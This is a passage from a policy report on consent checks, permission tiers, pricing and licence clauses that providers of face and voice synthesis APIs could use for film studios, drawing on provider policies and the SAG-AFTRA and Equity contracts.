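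Some providers may refuse child voices. OpenAI bans them in its rules for voices created from a written description but doesn't repeat the ban in its instructions for recordings, so a studio with a child actor should ask OpenAI first. The block on sexual images of children must also cover adult actors made to look like children, so the provider should consider the character's apparent age as well as the actor's age.

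A studio using archive footage may have a licence from the film's owner but no permission from the people in it. Generating new speech for a politician in a 1970s interview requires the politician's consent or a reason, such as satire, for doing without it. Restoring scratched footage or adding colour requires neither, because it doesn't make anyone do or say something new. If the person is living, the provider can confirm their identity from documents and photographs of the period, since comparing voices recorded 50 years apart may be unreliable. Passers-by whom nobody can identify are best left unaltered or given invented faces.

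When a studio puts a star's face on a stunt double's body, the provider may check only for the consent of the star, whose portrait the customer uploaded. But the double's body is recognisable too, and the double may not want a violent or sexual performance attributed to someone else or altered after the shoot. Both should agree to the finished combination. This matters most for nude scenes, where the star may have agreed to a love scene but not to being shown naked with another person's body.

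### What written proof should contain and who should keep it

A signed release can replace the live check in these cases, but a document uploaded by the customer offers little assurance until someone confirms it. The provider should contact the performer, or their agent, lawyer or union representative, using contact details it has found independently. Talent agencies have reason to cooperate. United Talent Agency, for example, has called for "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" when platforms use its clients' likenesses (quoted in MPR News, 2025). However, agents earn a commission on the deal, so the provider should confirm nude scenes or an unusually broad licence with the performer directly.

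The release can fit on one page if it covers the following:

- the performer's legal name, stage name and independent contact;
- the customer and the production;
- whether the customer may use the face, the voice or both, and in which scenes or languages;
- explicit permission for any nudity, sexual content or extreme violence;
- the start and end dates, and how the performer can withdraw.

Union agreements may impose further conditions on the studio. The provider needs only enough detail to recognise a request that goes beyond what the performer agreed to.

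The studio should keep the full contract, which will contain the fee and other private terms. The provider should keep the release, a note of how it confirmed the signature, and a record linking both to the approved face or voice. Leaving everything with the studio is risky, because a company set up for one film may dissolve soon afterward. The performer should have a copy too. Without one, an actor who finds an unexpected clip of herself can't easily tell whether the studio broke its promise or she agreed to more than she remembers.

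The provider should offer the written route only to customers whose identity it has verified, and should have a person review each case. Forging a letter takes much less effort than defeating a good live check, so a written route open to everyone would attract the people the live check had stopped. For the same reason, the release should unlock only one face or voice, and the customer's other uploads should still go through the usual check.

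### When a performer withdraws consent

A provider can stop future use fairly easily if the model runs on its own servers. When a customer deletes a custom voice, xAI removes it along with the underlying audio, and any later request for that voice fails. OpenAI's system also returns an error for a revoked voice. For faces, the provider can disable the reference pictures and delete any fine-tuned variant trained on them. It can't recall files that have already been generated or any copy of the variant that it let the customer download.

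Performers need a way to start this process themselves. According to xAI's documentation, customers handle deletion through their own accounts, which doesn't help an actor who has fallen out with the customer. Sora's users could revoke access directly. When a provider confirms a performer's consent, it could send the performer a private link to a page that shows which customers may use the likeness and has a button to object.

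The right response depends on the reason for the objection. If the performer says the signature was forged or the studio has gone beyond the agreed scenes, the provider should suspend use of the likeness immediately, then investigate. A delay of a few days may cost an honest studio money, but continuing could add to an abuse the provider now knows about.

A harder case is a person who validly agrees and then changes their mind. A studio can't reasonably spend months on a film if an actor can withdraw the night before the last shot, but an actor shouldn't have to provide new performances indefinitely. A notice period is a sensible compromise, and ElevenLabs lets people set one when they share a voice. During that period, the studio could finish the scenes listed in the release but not begin new ones. Nude scenes should be an exception. The provider should stop generating them at once, because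 the EU's ban depends on the person's consent and a provider shouldn't have to argue in court that an earlier agreement still counts.

When consent ends, the provider should normally delete the voice model and the face data, because it has no further use for them. But it may need the release and the log of past requests to show that the earlier work was authorised, or to help the performer prove that some of it wasn't. It can keep those records for a fixed period under restricted access without keeping anything that could generate new speech or video.

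## Dividing access into permissions and tiers

After checking the customer and the people depicted, a provider still has to decide which permissions to grant. The "unrestricted" access a customer may request covers at least nine separate settings, and most productions need only a few. A war film, for example, may need realistic wounds and the face of one actor who has signed a release, but it doesn't need nudity or anyone else's face.

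| Permission | Who needs it | What it lets an abuser do |
|---|---|---|
| Depict real people | Productions that alter an actor's performance | Fake anyone whose photograph or voice is online, unless the provider limits the permission to named people |
| Depict public figures | Biographies, satire, licensed advertising | Invent speeches and endorsements |
| Depict children | Family dramas, films about someone's childhood | Bully a classmate, or make abuse imagery if another filter fails |
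| Show violence | War, crime and horror films | Threaten a person with a video of their own death, or fake an attack |
| Show nudity | Love scenes, medical films | Make NCII |
| Generate in bulk | Dubbing a series, long effects sequences | Run a nudification site or a fraud campaign |
| Remove watermarks | Cinema releases, for the visible mark only | Pass a fake off as a recording |
| Switch off logs or staff review | Studios with unreleased scripts | Leave no evidence for the victim or the police |
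| Fine-tune on a person | De-ageing, or a face that must stay consistent for a whole series | Keep a reusable tool for faking that person |

Combinations of permissions matter more than single permissions. A customer who can generate nudity only with invented faces has little means of abusing a particular person. One who can animate photographs of anyone, but only with the subject fully clothed, can still deceive and embarrass people. A provider that gives the same customer both permissions has built a nudification service. The risk of high volume similarly depends on whose voices the customer can use. Thousands of sentences in one consenting narrator's voice carry much less risk than one sentence in each of thousands of strangers' voices.

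Content permissions therefore work better when they are attached to a likeness than to an account. Suppose a studio has approval for two actors. Anna's release covers violence and nudity, and Ben's covers only violence. The provider's software compares the faces in each upload with the approved ones. If a shot contains only Anna, the software applies her permissions. If it contains both actors, the software allows only what both releases cover, which is violence. If it contains a real face that nobody has approved, the software rejects the request. The software repeats the comparison on the finished video, because a written prompt can produce a recognisable face without any upload.

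This rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a scene where Anna is undressed and Ben is not, or a shot where make-up causes the face matching to fail. The studio needs someone at the provider who can approve a single shot within hours.

Nine on-off settings allow 512 combinations, too many for staff to assess individually, so providers group permissions into tiers. A sensible tier is based on which checks a customer has passed, and leaves risky permissions off until a project needs them. The procedure for cybersecurity defenders described earlier also has several levels of access, but it can't show whether tiers reduce the misuse of likenesses. A network defender's job is some evidence of a good purpose, but a job in film is no evidence that the person in a photograph has agreed.

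### What providers let customers change

Google's published list of separate limits for its video model Veo is among the more detailed. Google Cloud sorts blocked requests into categories such as violence, sexual content and hate, each with its own error codes. Two categories cover who appears on screen. Veo blocks depictions of children unless the customer changes a setting called personGeneration to "allow_all" and Google has put the customer's project on an allowlist, a list of approved exceptions. It also blocks photorealistic depictions of prominent people, apparently with the same kind of exception. Google mentions no allowlist for the other categories, so a customer making a war film has no published way to request more violence.

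A "project" here is a subdivision of a Google Cloud account, not a film. Google Cloud doesn't mention limiting an approval to one child or one licensed star, so the exception may allow far more than a production needs.

Google's limits also vary by product and region. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* defines the adults-only setting for still images as "including celebrities", the group that Veo blocks. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, Gemini API customers in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa can use Veo 3 and 3.1 only with the adults-only setting.

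The newer Gemini Omni Flash is stricter in some ways. Google does not accept uploaded images of "certain recognizable people" and lists no exception. Customers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland can't edit uploaded video, so an effects studio in London couldn't use the model to alter footage of its own actor, even with the actor's signed consent. Nobody can use it to edit a voice, and every video carries an invisible watermark.

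Microsoft lets every customer using the AI models it sells through its Azure cloud service choose how severe content must be before a filter blocks it. Customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and a separate form covers changes to abuse monitoring. Only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for either. The scheme covers AI models in general, not face synthesis in particular, but the separate forms are worth copying because a customer may need only one of these changes. For example, a horror film may need weaker filters but no secrecy, while a studio protecting an unreleased script may need only secrecy. A provider should be reluctant to grant both to one customer, since Microsoft warns that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" when people don't review the records.

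The video company Runway offers one permission without approval and does not offer the others. Runway's *Content Moderation System* says API customers can make the filter for recognisable public figures less strict by adding a setting to the request, and it mentions no application or check. Runware, a reseller, lets its own customers change this setting from "auto" to "low".

For everything else, Runway's *Why is my input getting content moderated?* rules out exceptions "regardless of the intent of your input or final project". The support team can't disable moderation for an account, a project or a topic. Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) mentions separate terms for enterprise customers, but the support page doesn't exempt them. Runway lets a stranger loosen the block on politicians, but its support team won't loosen any other block for a studio with a signed actor. This seems the wrong way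 round for film production, although the policy is cheap to run and treats every customer alike.

Voice companies can also restrict a permission by customer or by employee. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies to get written approval, which covers only the services and uses that ElevenLabs specifies. The company also reserves the right to require approval or extra safeguards for other risky uses. According to the software company Fora Soft (2026), cloning has been a separate permission within a customer's team since 26 October. A dubbing company can now limit cloning to the staff who keep the consent records, which should make it harder for one employee to misuse the account.

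### What a price stops

Providers often unlock voice cloning for users who pay. ElevenLabs offers instant clones from its $6 plan, which costs $1 for the first month, and professional clones from its $22 plan. The more expensive plans mainly add volume.

| Plan | Monthly price | Speech included | Custom voices | Professional clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $6 | about 30 minutes | 10 | none |
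| Creator | $22 | about 121 minutes | 30 | 1 |
| Pro | $99 | about 600 minutes | 160 | 1 |
| Scale | $299 | about 1,800 minutes | 660 | 3 |
| Business | $990 | about 6,000 minutes | 2,200 | 10 |

Half an hour of speech is enough for 60 half-minute calls pleading for bail money. At the first month's price, each call costs less than two cents, which won't deter anyone hoping to steal thousands of dollars. The price won't deter many people who want sexual images either, since nudification sites already charge more and still find customers.

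A small charge stops some people. Many children have no payment card, and some adults won't want the purchase to appear on a statement their partner reads. Paying also makes throwaway accounts more expensive and gives the police a name to start from, unless the card is stolen. These effects fall mostly on casual abusers.

Raising the price doesn't make the customer any safer. A Business customer can keep 220 times as many custom voices as a Starter customer, at 45 cents per voice, and the plan list mentions no additional consent check. A dubbing company might need 2,200 voices, but so might someone who clones strangers in bulk. OpenAI's published limit of 20 recorded voices per organisation is a better safeguard, because a customer can't simply pay to exceed it.

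A tier based on verification requires evidence that is hard to produce without the right to use the likeness. A profitable fraudster can pay $990 more easily than a film student can, but can't easily get a stranger to read a new phrase into a microphone. Speechify's API requires both payment and verification. A request to clone a voice on the free plan returns an error, and paying customers still have to pass the live challenge.

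The cost of computing is a stronger barrier for video. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a price of $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0, so a five-second clip costs $1.50, several times what a nudification site charges for an image. That price would discourage someone from making hundreds of clips, but not from making one. Runway also charges the full price for requests that its filter rejects, and suspends accounts that make too many of them. This makes it expensive for an abuser to probe the filter, but a studio also has to pay when the filter wrongly rejects a scene with stage blood.

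### Four applicants

The table below gives the permissions a cautious provider could reasonably grant to four invented applicants. The figures are also invented. All four applicants keep the invisible watermark and a record of who generated what.

| | Effects studio | Dubbing start-up | Documentary maker | Photo app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | One actor's face | Voices of speakers who pass a live check | One dead politician's voice | The user's own face, after a liveness check |
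| Public figures | Only that actor, if famous | Only those who pass the check | Only that politician | None |
| Violence | Allowed in six listed scenes | Default filter | Default filter | Default filter |
| Nudity | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Volume | 10,000 short clips in three months | Rises with the number of verified speakers | 15 finished minutes, plus retakes | A few clips per user per day |
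| Fine-tuning | On the provider's servers | None | On the provider's servers | None |

The effects studio is making a war film in which a 60-year-old actor has to look 25. His release lists six battle scenes and permits graphic injuries, and the provider has confirmed it with his agent. The provider should be able to approve the request quickly, because the release specifies who appears and what happens to him, and the provider could easily spot an upload of anyone else's face. The studio needs a fine-tuned model to make the younger face consistent, but the provider keeps that model so it can delete it later. The volume limit allows 50 shots with 200 attempts at each.

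If the director decides that the enemy should strip the character before shooting him, the scene falls outside the release, and nudity stays blocked until the actor agrees to it in writing.

The dubbing start-up translates online videos and recreates each speaker's voice in the new language. The provider can limit the start-up to speakers who pass a live check, and to speech that translates what they say in the uploaded footage. To check the translation, software would transcribe the footage, translate it and compare the result with the requested script. The comparison has to be loose because writers often reword dubbed lines to fit the lips, but it would still catch a script unrelated to the footage, such as a plea for bail money in a cooking video.

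Live checks are manageable for a series with 12 regular speakers but would be impractical for a film with 300 street interviews, where a stock voice makes more sense. ElevenLabs' rule for professional clones would be even slower, because each speaker has to create a clone and share it. If users can type their own scripts, the start-up is selling general voice cloning, whatever it calls the product, and the provider should assess it as a reseller.

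The documentary maker works alone and wants a dead politician's voice to read letters he wrote but never recorded. Current rules make this difficult. ElevenLabs requires speakers to verify professional clones of their voices, which a dead man can't do. According to Fora Soft, ElevenLabs' block on public figures covers politicians, and its policy prohibits impersonating candidates and officials even when the customer claims to have authorisation.

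ElevenLabs has a separate route for some famous voices. According to its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, studios and independent creators can request a voice for uses such as documentary narration. The person or estate approves each project individually, which can take several weeks or longer. The catalogue includes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the poet Maya Angelou but no real politicians, though customers may suggest additions.

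Other voice providers set different limits. LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* bans copying a voice "without consent or legal right", which seems to allow copying a dead person's voice under a licence from their estate. Typecast's *Usage policy* prohibits political messaging without the company's written permission, so a filmmaker might need permission for a film about a politician even if it has no campaign purpose.

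A provider could compare the script with copies of the letters, approve this voice for that fixed script, and require an on-screen statement that the voice is synthetic. The words are the politician's own, so the film adds only the sound. The estate's agreement would make the decision easier, but where the law doesn't require it, a refusal shouldn't be decisive, because a politician's heirs have an obvious motive to block a critical film. The decision would change if the script included even one invented sentence, since the audience couldn't distinguish it from the real letters, or if the film were due for release shortly before an election in which his daughter is a candidate.

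The photo app would let users upload any picture and make the people in it dance, hug or kiss. This is the riskiest application of the four, because anonymous users choose who appears. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, which mentions "hug" and "kiss" by name, allows users to upload only themselves or people who have given explicit, informed consent. The rule is a good one, but without a technical check, a user can break it with a single upload.

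The provider should therefore refuse the app as proposed and offer a narrower version. Users could animate their own faces after a liveness check, along with pets, drawings and invented people. If a picture showed two people, both would have to pass the check. These limits would also prevent someone from animating a photo of a dead grandmother. That use is probably harmless, but the provider can't distinguish her from an elderly neighbour. The provider could accept a broader version if the app sent each person in the picture a link to a consent check that the provider itself ran. Friends could then appear together, although the nudity filter would have to stay on for everyone.

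### Fairness to independent film-makers

The main fairness objection is that these schemes favour large studios, which are more likely to have an account manager they can ask for access. Google has an allowlist, but several small customers have ended up requesting access on its public forums.

One of them is the documentary company tanukifilms, in *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. It wants to animate childhood photographs of women who are now mothers and grandmothers, so that each woman's younger self seems to sit in the interview chair and nod, smile or look bored. The women supplied the photographs and signed releases, but Veo blocks the photographs because they show children.

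In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, the company WODI reports that Veo rejects pictures of WODI's founder, who has consented. The error code belongs to the category for prominent people, so either the filter mistook him for somebody famous or the category is wider than Google's description. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost reports having a signed licence from an artist and the artist's agency. Xerost asked whether there was a review process or any way to test the product before launch. The reply advised contacting a sales representative "if you have one", or trying another forum.

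A customer in *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594* couldn't file a request without paid support, the barrier described earlier. Another customer, in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), attributes some failed requests to the limit of ten a day on Google's first paid tier. An effects artist could use up that allowance on one shot.

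These are the customers' own accounts, and nobody has verified their licences. The posts show that a small company with apparently good paperwork may not know where to send it. We can't tell from them how often Google grants exceptions, because people with an account manager have no need to post on a forum.

Providers have a commercial reason for this. If a review takes three hours of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $180. A customer on a $22 monthly plan takes more than eight months to pay that much, while one on a $990 plan takes less than a week, even before computing costs. A large studio also has more money to compensate a victim. These are fair reasons to charge for a review or to ask a small applicant for more evidence, but they don't justify giving that applicant no way to apply, especially since a studio's size is no evidence of whether an actor has agreed.

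A uniform refusal like Runway's avoids favouritism but still affects customers unequally. A large production can hire a specialist company to build a model of its actor, as *Here* did. A solo film-maker has to drop the shot or use an open-weight model.

Approval by project is the most promising remedy, because a narrow permission needs less proof than a broad one. For tanukifilms, a provider could approve the specific photographs rather than images of children in general, keep every content filter on, allow 50 clips and end access on a fixed date. If the company was lying, it could misuse only those pictures, and only for mild animation. The provider could cover some of the staff time by charging a review fee that the customer gets back as credits.

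If a small company lacks some of the evidence a provider wants, another organisation can vouch for it instead. A guild can confirm that a film-maker is a member with real credits. An insurer could also vouch, because distributors commonly expect a film to have errors-and-omissions insurance. This covers claims such as defamation and unauthorised use of a likeness, so the insurer has reason to ask about releases. The organisation that vouches should have something to lose, so the provider could stop accepting its word after repeated abuse.

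Relying on guilds and insurers to vouch for applicants leaves out newcomers. A first-time director may not belong to a guild, and many productions buy this insurance only shortly before distribution, after most of the effects work is done. Film schools, public broadcasters and grant-giving funds could vouch for some of these people, and providers could give the rest access for a small first project with tight limits.

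Appeals need to cover refused permissions as well as suspended accounts. ElevenLabs and Runway both publish a way to contest enforcement, but that doesn't help an applicant who never got access. A refusal should name the missing evidence, such as a guardian's signature, without explaining how the filters detect abuse. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal promptly, since a filmmaker can't use a permission that arrives after the edit is finished.

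Providers could also let applicants test a model before they apply. Xerost could not run a single trial with the licensed artist's picture. A provider could license the faces and voices of a few actors and let any customer try them at low resolution, with a visible watermark. A film-maker could then find out whether a shot is possible before asking an actor, an estate or an insurer to sign anything.

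## Licensing to film and visual effects studios

Film studios can get face and voice synthesis in four main ways. They can hire a specialist vendor, run licensed software on their own machines, have a model trained on their own footage, or negotiate an enterprise contract for an ordinary API. A different party holds the actor's likeness in each arrangement, so the provider needs different terms for each.

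### Four ways to license the tools

The studio sends footage or recordings to a specialist vendor, whose staff run the model and return finished shots or audio. Respeecher worked this way on *The Brutalist*, as did Metaphysic on *Here*. The studio never receives a tool that could fake somebody else, and the vendor's staff would probably notice a request that had nothing to do with the film.

However, the vendor may have a detailed model of the actor, and the vendor can be sold. In February 2025, about three months after *Here* reached cinemas, Brahma, an AI company set up by the effects group DNEG, announced that it was buying Metaphysic. After such a sale, a company the actor has never dealt with may hold networks trained on his younger face.

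Flawless, another specialist, alters footage of actors' mouths to match new dialogue. In 2025 the Swedish film *Watch the Skies* opened in American cinemas in an English version made this way, with the original actors re-recording their own lines. Flawless also sells DeepEditor, editing software that lets a production change a line after the shoot.

A studio can also run the software itself. Nuke, a program effects artists use to combine the layers of a shot, has included a machine-learning tool called CopyCat since 2021. An artist corrects a few frames by hand, for example by smoothing wrinkles, and CopyCat trains a small network on the studio's computers to make the same change to the remaining frames. The software company doesn't see the footage, so it can't tell whose face is in it. This matters little when the tool only repeats an artist's own work, but much more with a general video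 model such as MiniMax's H3, which can animate anyone's photograph without MiniMax seeing the result.

In September 2024 Runway agreed to train a custom model on Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 films and television programmes. A year later, TheWrap reported that the library was too small to train a capable model and that nobody was sure who could authorise new footage of the actors in it. Lionsgate replied that the work was going to plan. For other providers, the uncertainty over who can authorise footage matters more than the library's size, because a larger library wouldn't resolve it.

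In an agreement announced in December 2025, Disney licensed more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI for use in Sora and agreed to build products with OpenAI's API under an ordinary contract. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so it covered Darth Vader's helmet, for example, but not James Earl Jones's voice. OpenAI closed the Sora app four months later, and Disney reportedly dropped a planned $1 billion investment. A studio that builds its effects around a hosted model should therefore ask for enough notice of a shutdown to finish the film.

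### The American performers' contract

Most large American productions work under a contract between the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the studios' association, the AMPTP. The 2023 version, which followed a strike, introduced rules on digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains these rules to members.

A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, or tell the actor at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, and the actor signs or initials that clause separately so the producer can't hide it in the standard conditions. The fee is based on the producer's good-faith estimate of how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. An actor whose replica saves four days of shooting normally earns at least four days' minimum pay, with exceptions such as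 scenes in which the actor also performed in person.

An actor's consent covers one project. A producer can get consent for a whole trilogy at the start, but only by naming the films, describing each use and employing the actor on every film. If the plan changes, the producer has to ask again, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*.

The studio owns an actor's digital replica. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) compares the replica to a film clip, which a studio owns but can't reuse without the actor's agreement and, usually, payment. A provider shouldn't accept proof of ownership as proof of consent.

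A new SAG-AFTRA contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members ratified it with 91.42% of the vote, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The table shows the main changes, based on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the union's guides to the earlier terms.

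| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Not stated explicitly | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Change that stays within what was "scripted" | Unclear which script counts | Only a script the actor had by the last day they performed the scene |
| Replica the producer didn't create, such as the actor's own | Consent required, pay open to negotiation | Minimum of one day's pay, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
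| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Storage | No rule | Access only for people with a legitimate business need, and reasonable protection against theft |
| Sale of the replica to another company | Buyer needs consent for any new use | Original producer also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the rules in writing |
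| Use during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Barred where the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The change to the scanning rules matters most to an API provider. A fine-tuned variant requires only pictures, not a scan, and a studio has plenty of pictures once shooting starts. Under the new wording, a studio can't avoid the consent rules by skipping the scan.

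The new contract also prohibits the use of a child's replica in nude or sexual scenes. Its rules on training are weaker. A producer who is paid to let an outside company train a public, commercial AI system on union performances has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal. The clause doesn't require the actors' consent, and it doesn't appear to cover a model that only the studio can use. A provider that trains a private model for a studio will therefore have to ask for itself whether the actors consented.

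A studio may prefer to generate a person who doesn't exist. The provider then has nobody to ask for consent, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA restricts the use of these generated performers, which it calls synthetics. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that producers must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define that phrase. The union's chief negotiator expects each case to take about a month.

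An invented face can also combine features of real actors. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who prompts a model for one named actor's eyes and another's nose needs both actors' consent if the result resembles them. A provider can check prompts for actors' names much more easily than it can judge whether a generated feature resembles a real actor's.

### Equity and Netflix

British performers may soon have similar rules. Their union, Equity, and the producers' association Pact negotiated a three-year offer that would take effect in January 2027. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November. A brief search found no published result, so a provider should confirm the outcome before relying on the terms.

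Equity's public summary gives few details about replicas. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays a Guardian report that producers would need permission for each project, pay to use a replica and restrict access to people with a business need. They also couldn't use replicas during a strike where consent is required. Equity told members that the offer doesn't explicitly protect against using their performances to train AI, although the union had asked for this. These terms closely resemble the new American ones. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* quotes Equity's general secretary describing the American deal as a "floor" for the British talks.

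British performers had some leverage. In a non-binding ballot in late 2025, 99.6% of those who voted said they would refuse to be scanned on set. According to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*, Pact replied that most productions don't scan their cast. That offers limited reassurance, because a production can now build a replica from ordinary footage.

Netflix sets its own conditions for the companies that make its programmes. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* notes that these also apply to vendors, which probably include effects subcontractors. Partners must tell Netflix about any planned use of generative AI. The trade site IBC reports that they may not create a replica of a real performer without explicit, documented consent, and must follow union rules. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* adds that partners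 should take care with changes that significantly alter a performance's emotional tone, delivery or intent.

Netflix also gives productions a short list of principles to check, including that AI tools should not store, reuse or train on a production's material. A partner who can't confirm every principle has to ask Netflix, which may require written approval, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. The rule against storing material creates a problem for a provider that keeps records to investigate abuse. The provider can still serve the production, but it should tell the studio exactly what it records before the studio answers Netflix's questions.

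### What union membership proves

A union production should have a separately signed clause for each replica that requires consent. The provider can ask to see that clause, which describes the use and is easier for the studio to share than the whole contract. A studio's statement that it is a union production gives the provider reason to expect that the clause exists, but doesn't confirm it.

The union's rules allow some replicas without consent. The American contract exempts replicas of people who don't work on the film when the First Amendment protects the use, including in satire and biographical drama. A union studio can therefore make a replica of a living actor say things even if the actor objects. Producers can also make many routine edits without consent, such as adjusting pitch, continuity or a line of dialogue. Until the new dubbing rule takes effect, a union film can dub its star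 into German with a clone of her voice without asking her. A provider that wants consent in these cases must require it itself.

An actor's signature doesn't prove that she had much choice. A producer may refuse to hire somebody who won't agree to a replica, as SAG-AFTRA tells its members. A star can negotiate, but an unknown actor may sign because she needs the part. The provider can't fix this unequal bargaining power, but it can refuse vague or unusually broad permissions.

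The film contract also doesn't cover advertising or video games. American union advertising has a separate 2025 agreement. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025) explain in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* that it sets terms for generating new performances without the performer present, and DLA Piper (2025) describes the same 48-hour notice as in film. Video games have their own replica rules, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. An actor's signature for a film therefore doesn't authorise an accompanying advertisement or game.

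The union's agreement with Narrativ, a platform that licenses performers' voices for audio advertisements, gives performers closer control. They review each brand's offer, which must identify the product, before they agree (SAG-AFTRA). A provider could require the same for advertising generally, because people often care more about what they endorse than about which company makes the recording.

Non-union productions have no such contract. They include many student films, online series and corporate videos, and advertisements by companies that hire performers directly. The provider therefore needs its own release or a live consent check for these productions. It should require at least as much as it would from a union studio, because the actors have no union to bring a complaint for them.

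Foreign subcontractors are a problem even on a union film. The American contract binds the producer, who may send shots to effects companies in several countries. An artist in Mumbai or Vancouver can legitimately need the replica for work but have no agreement with the union. If that artist copies it, the union can pursue the producer, but that doesn't recover the copy. Netflix passes its rules on to vendors, but the lawyer Mark Lezama points out that the rules will work only if partners comply (Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*).

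The provider isn't a party to any of these agreements and can't enforce them, so it has to write the protections it needs into its own licence.

### Clauses for the licence

| Clause | What could go wrong without it | The studio's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Named projects and people | An account approved for one film produces another film, or another actor | Casting is secret and changes late |
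| Proof of consent on request | The studio relies on a forged, expired or narrower release | Contracts reveal fees and plot |
| Limits on staff access | An employee fakes an ex-partner with the work account | Crews change every week |
| Logs | Nobody can tell who made an abusive clip | Records could reveal the story |
| Provenance marks removed only in the final cut | A leaked test shot passes for real footage | Marks make a shot harder to judge and edit |
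| Subcontractor duties | An effects company keeps the replica or shares its login | The studio can't supervise every supplier |
| Audit | The studio follows the rules only on paper | Outsiders would see unreleased work |
| Indemnity | An actor sues the provider over the studio's mistake | The studio can't accept unlimited liability |
| Deletion at the end | An old replica turns up in another film, or a thief gets it | Reshoots and sequels may need it |

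Several of these objections come from a concern about secrecy, which is reasonable because a list of approved faces could reveal a surprise appearance months before the premiere. The provider can file the production under a code name and let only two or three named employees see the real title and cast. The person who confirms an actor's release needs to know who the actor is but doesn't need the script. For late casting changes, the provider can promise to add a new actor within a day of receiving the actor's release.

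Logs don't have to contain the film either. For each request, the provider can record the time, the employee's login, the code name, the approved likeness and a hash of the finished file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can rebuild the picture from it. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so it won't match a copy that a social network has compressed. An invisible watermark with an account number can survive compression, and the log can then show which employee was using the account.

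A record of who directed each change could also help the studio show human input. An executive quoted in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) says Amazon's studio wants that input throughout the creative process so that copyright protects the result.

Editors can't judge a face with a label across it, so the provider could put a small visible mark in a corner of each test clip and deliver a clean, encrypted copy alongside it. When the director approves a shot, the studio would request the key for that clip. In the earlier example of a war film with 50 shots and 200 attempts at each, the studio would unlock 50 clips and leave 9,950 marked. The invisible mark should stay in the approved clips, and EU law will often require it. Heavy editing may damage that mark, so the studio should also keep a list of the synthetic shots in the finished film.

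The 2026 union contract weakens two of the other objections. A producer who has already promised to restrict replicas to people with a business need can hardly call individual logins unreasonable. Nor can the producer easily object to controls on subcontractors, since it has to keep the replica away from unauthorised people wherever the work happens. The provider should ask for a list of the companies involved, give each one its own accounts and require the studio to impose the same terms on them. The provider can then close one company's accounts without stopping the whole film.

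Audits are also more familiar to the industry than the objection suggests. Effects companies already undergo security assessments through the Trusted Partner Network, which the Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade body, owns. These assessments concern film leaks, so an assessor would need extra instructions to check whether the releases match the logs. An independent assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement could compare a random sample of requests with the releases and tell the provider only which ones failed. One check per production, plus another after a serious complaint, should be enough.

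An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. It is useful only if the company giving it can pay, and a company set up for one film may have no money left after the premiere. The provider should therefore ask the parent studio for a guarantee, or ask to be covered by the film's errors-and-omissions insurance. Studios will probably want a cap on the indemnity and, in return, a promise from the provider to cover claims over the material used to train its model. Both requests are fair. Even with an indemnity, the provider should still check consent, because money paid afterwards doesn't undo a fake, and some countries don't let companies pass regulators' fines on to others.

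Deletion is harder to agree on because films usually need more work after the studio declares them finished. The licence could let the studio keep the replica for 90 days after delivering the film, with an extension for a named reshoot. A possible sequel doesn't justify keeping the replica longer, since a sequel usually needs fresh consent. If the actor agrees, the studio can build a new replica from the footage it owns. Rebuilding takes some computing time, but deleting the old replica avoids leaving a working copy of the actor's face on a server for years.

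### Installing a model at the studio

Studios with very secret projects may refuse to send footage to an outside company. The provider then has to decide whether to install the model on the studio's machines, which keeps the footage in-house but takes away much of the provider's control over the model.

| | Hosted by the provider | Installed at the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased footage | Leaves the studio | Stays on the studio's network |
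| General model | Customers never receive the parameters | An employee or intruder could copy them |
| Actors' replicas | A break-in could expose the casts of many films | A break-in exposes that studio's casts |
| Filters and face matching | Customers can't remove them | A skilled administrator may be able to |
| Logs | Provider keeps them | Studio could lose or alter them |
| End of the licence | Provider switches off access | Provider relies on an expiring key or the studio's word |

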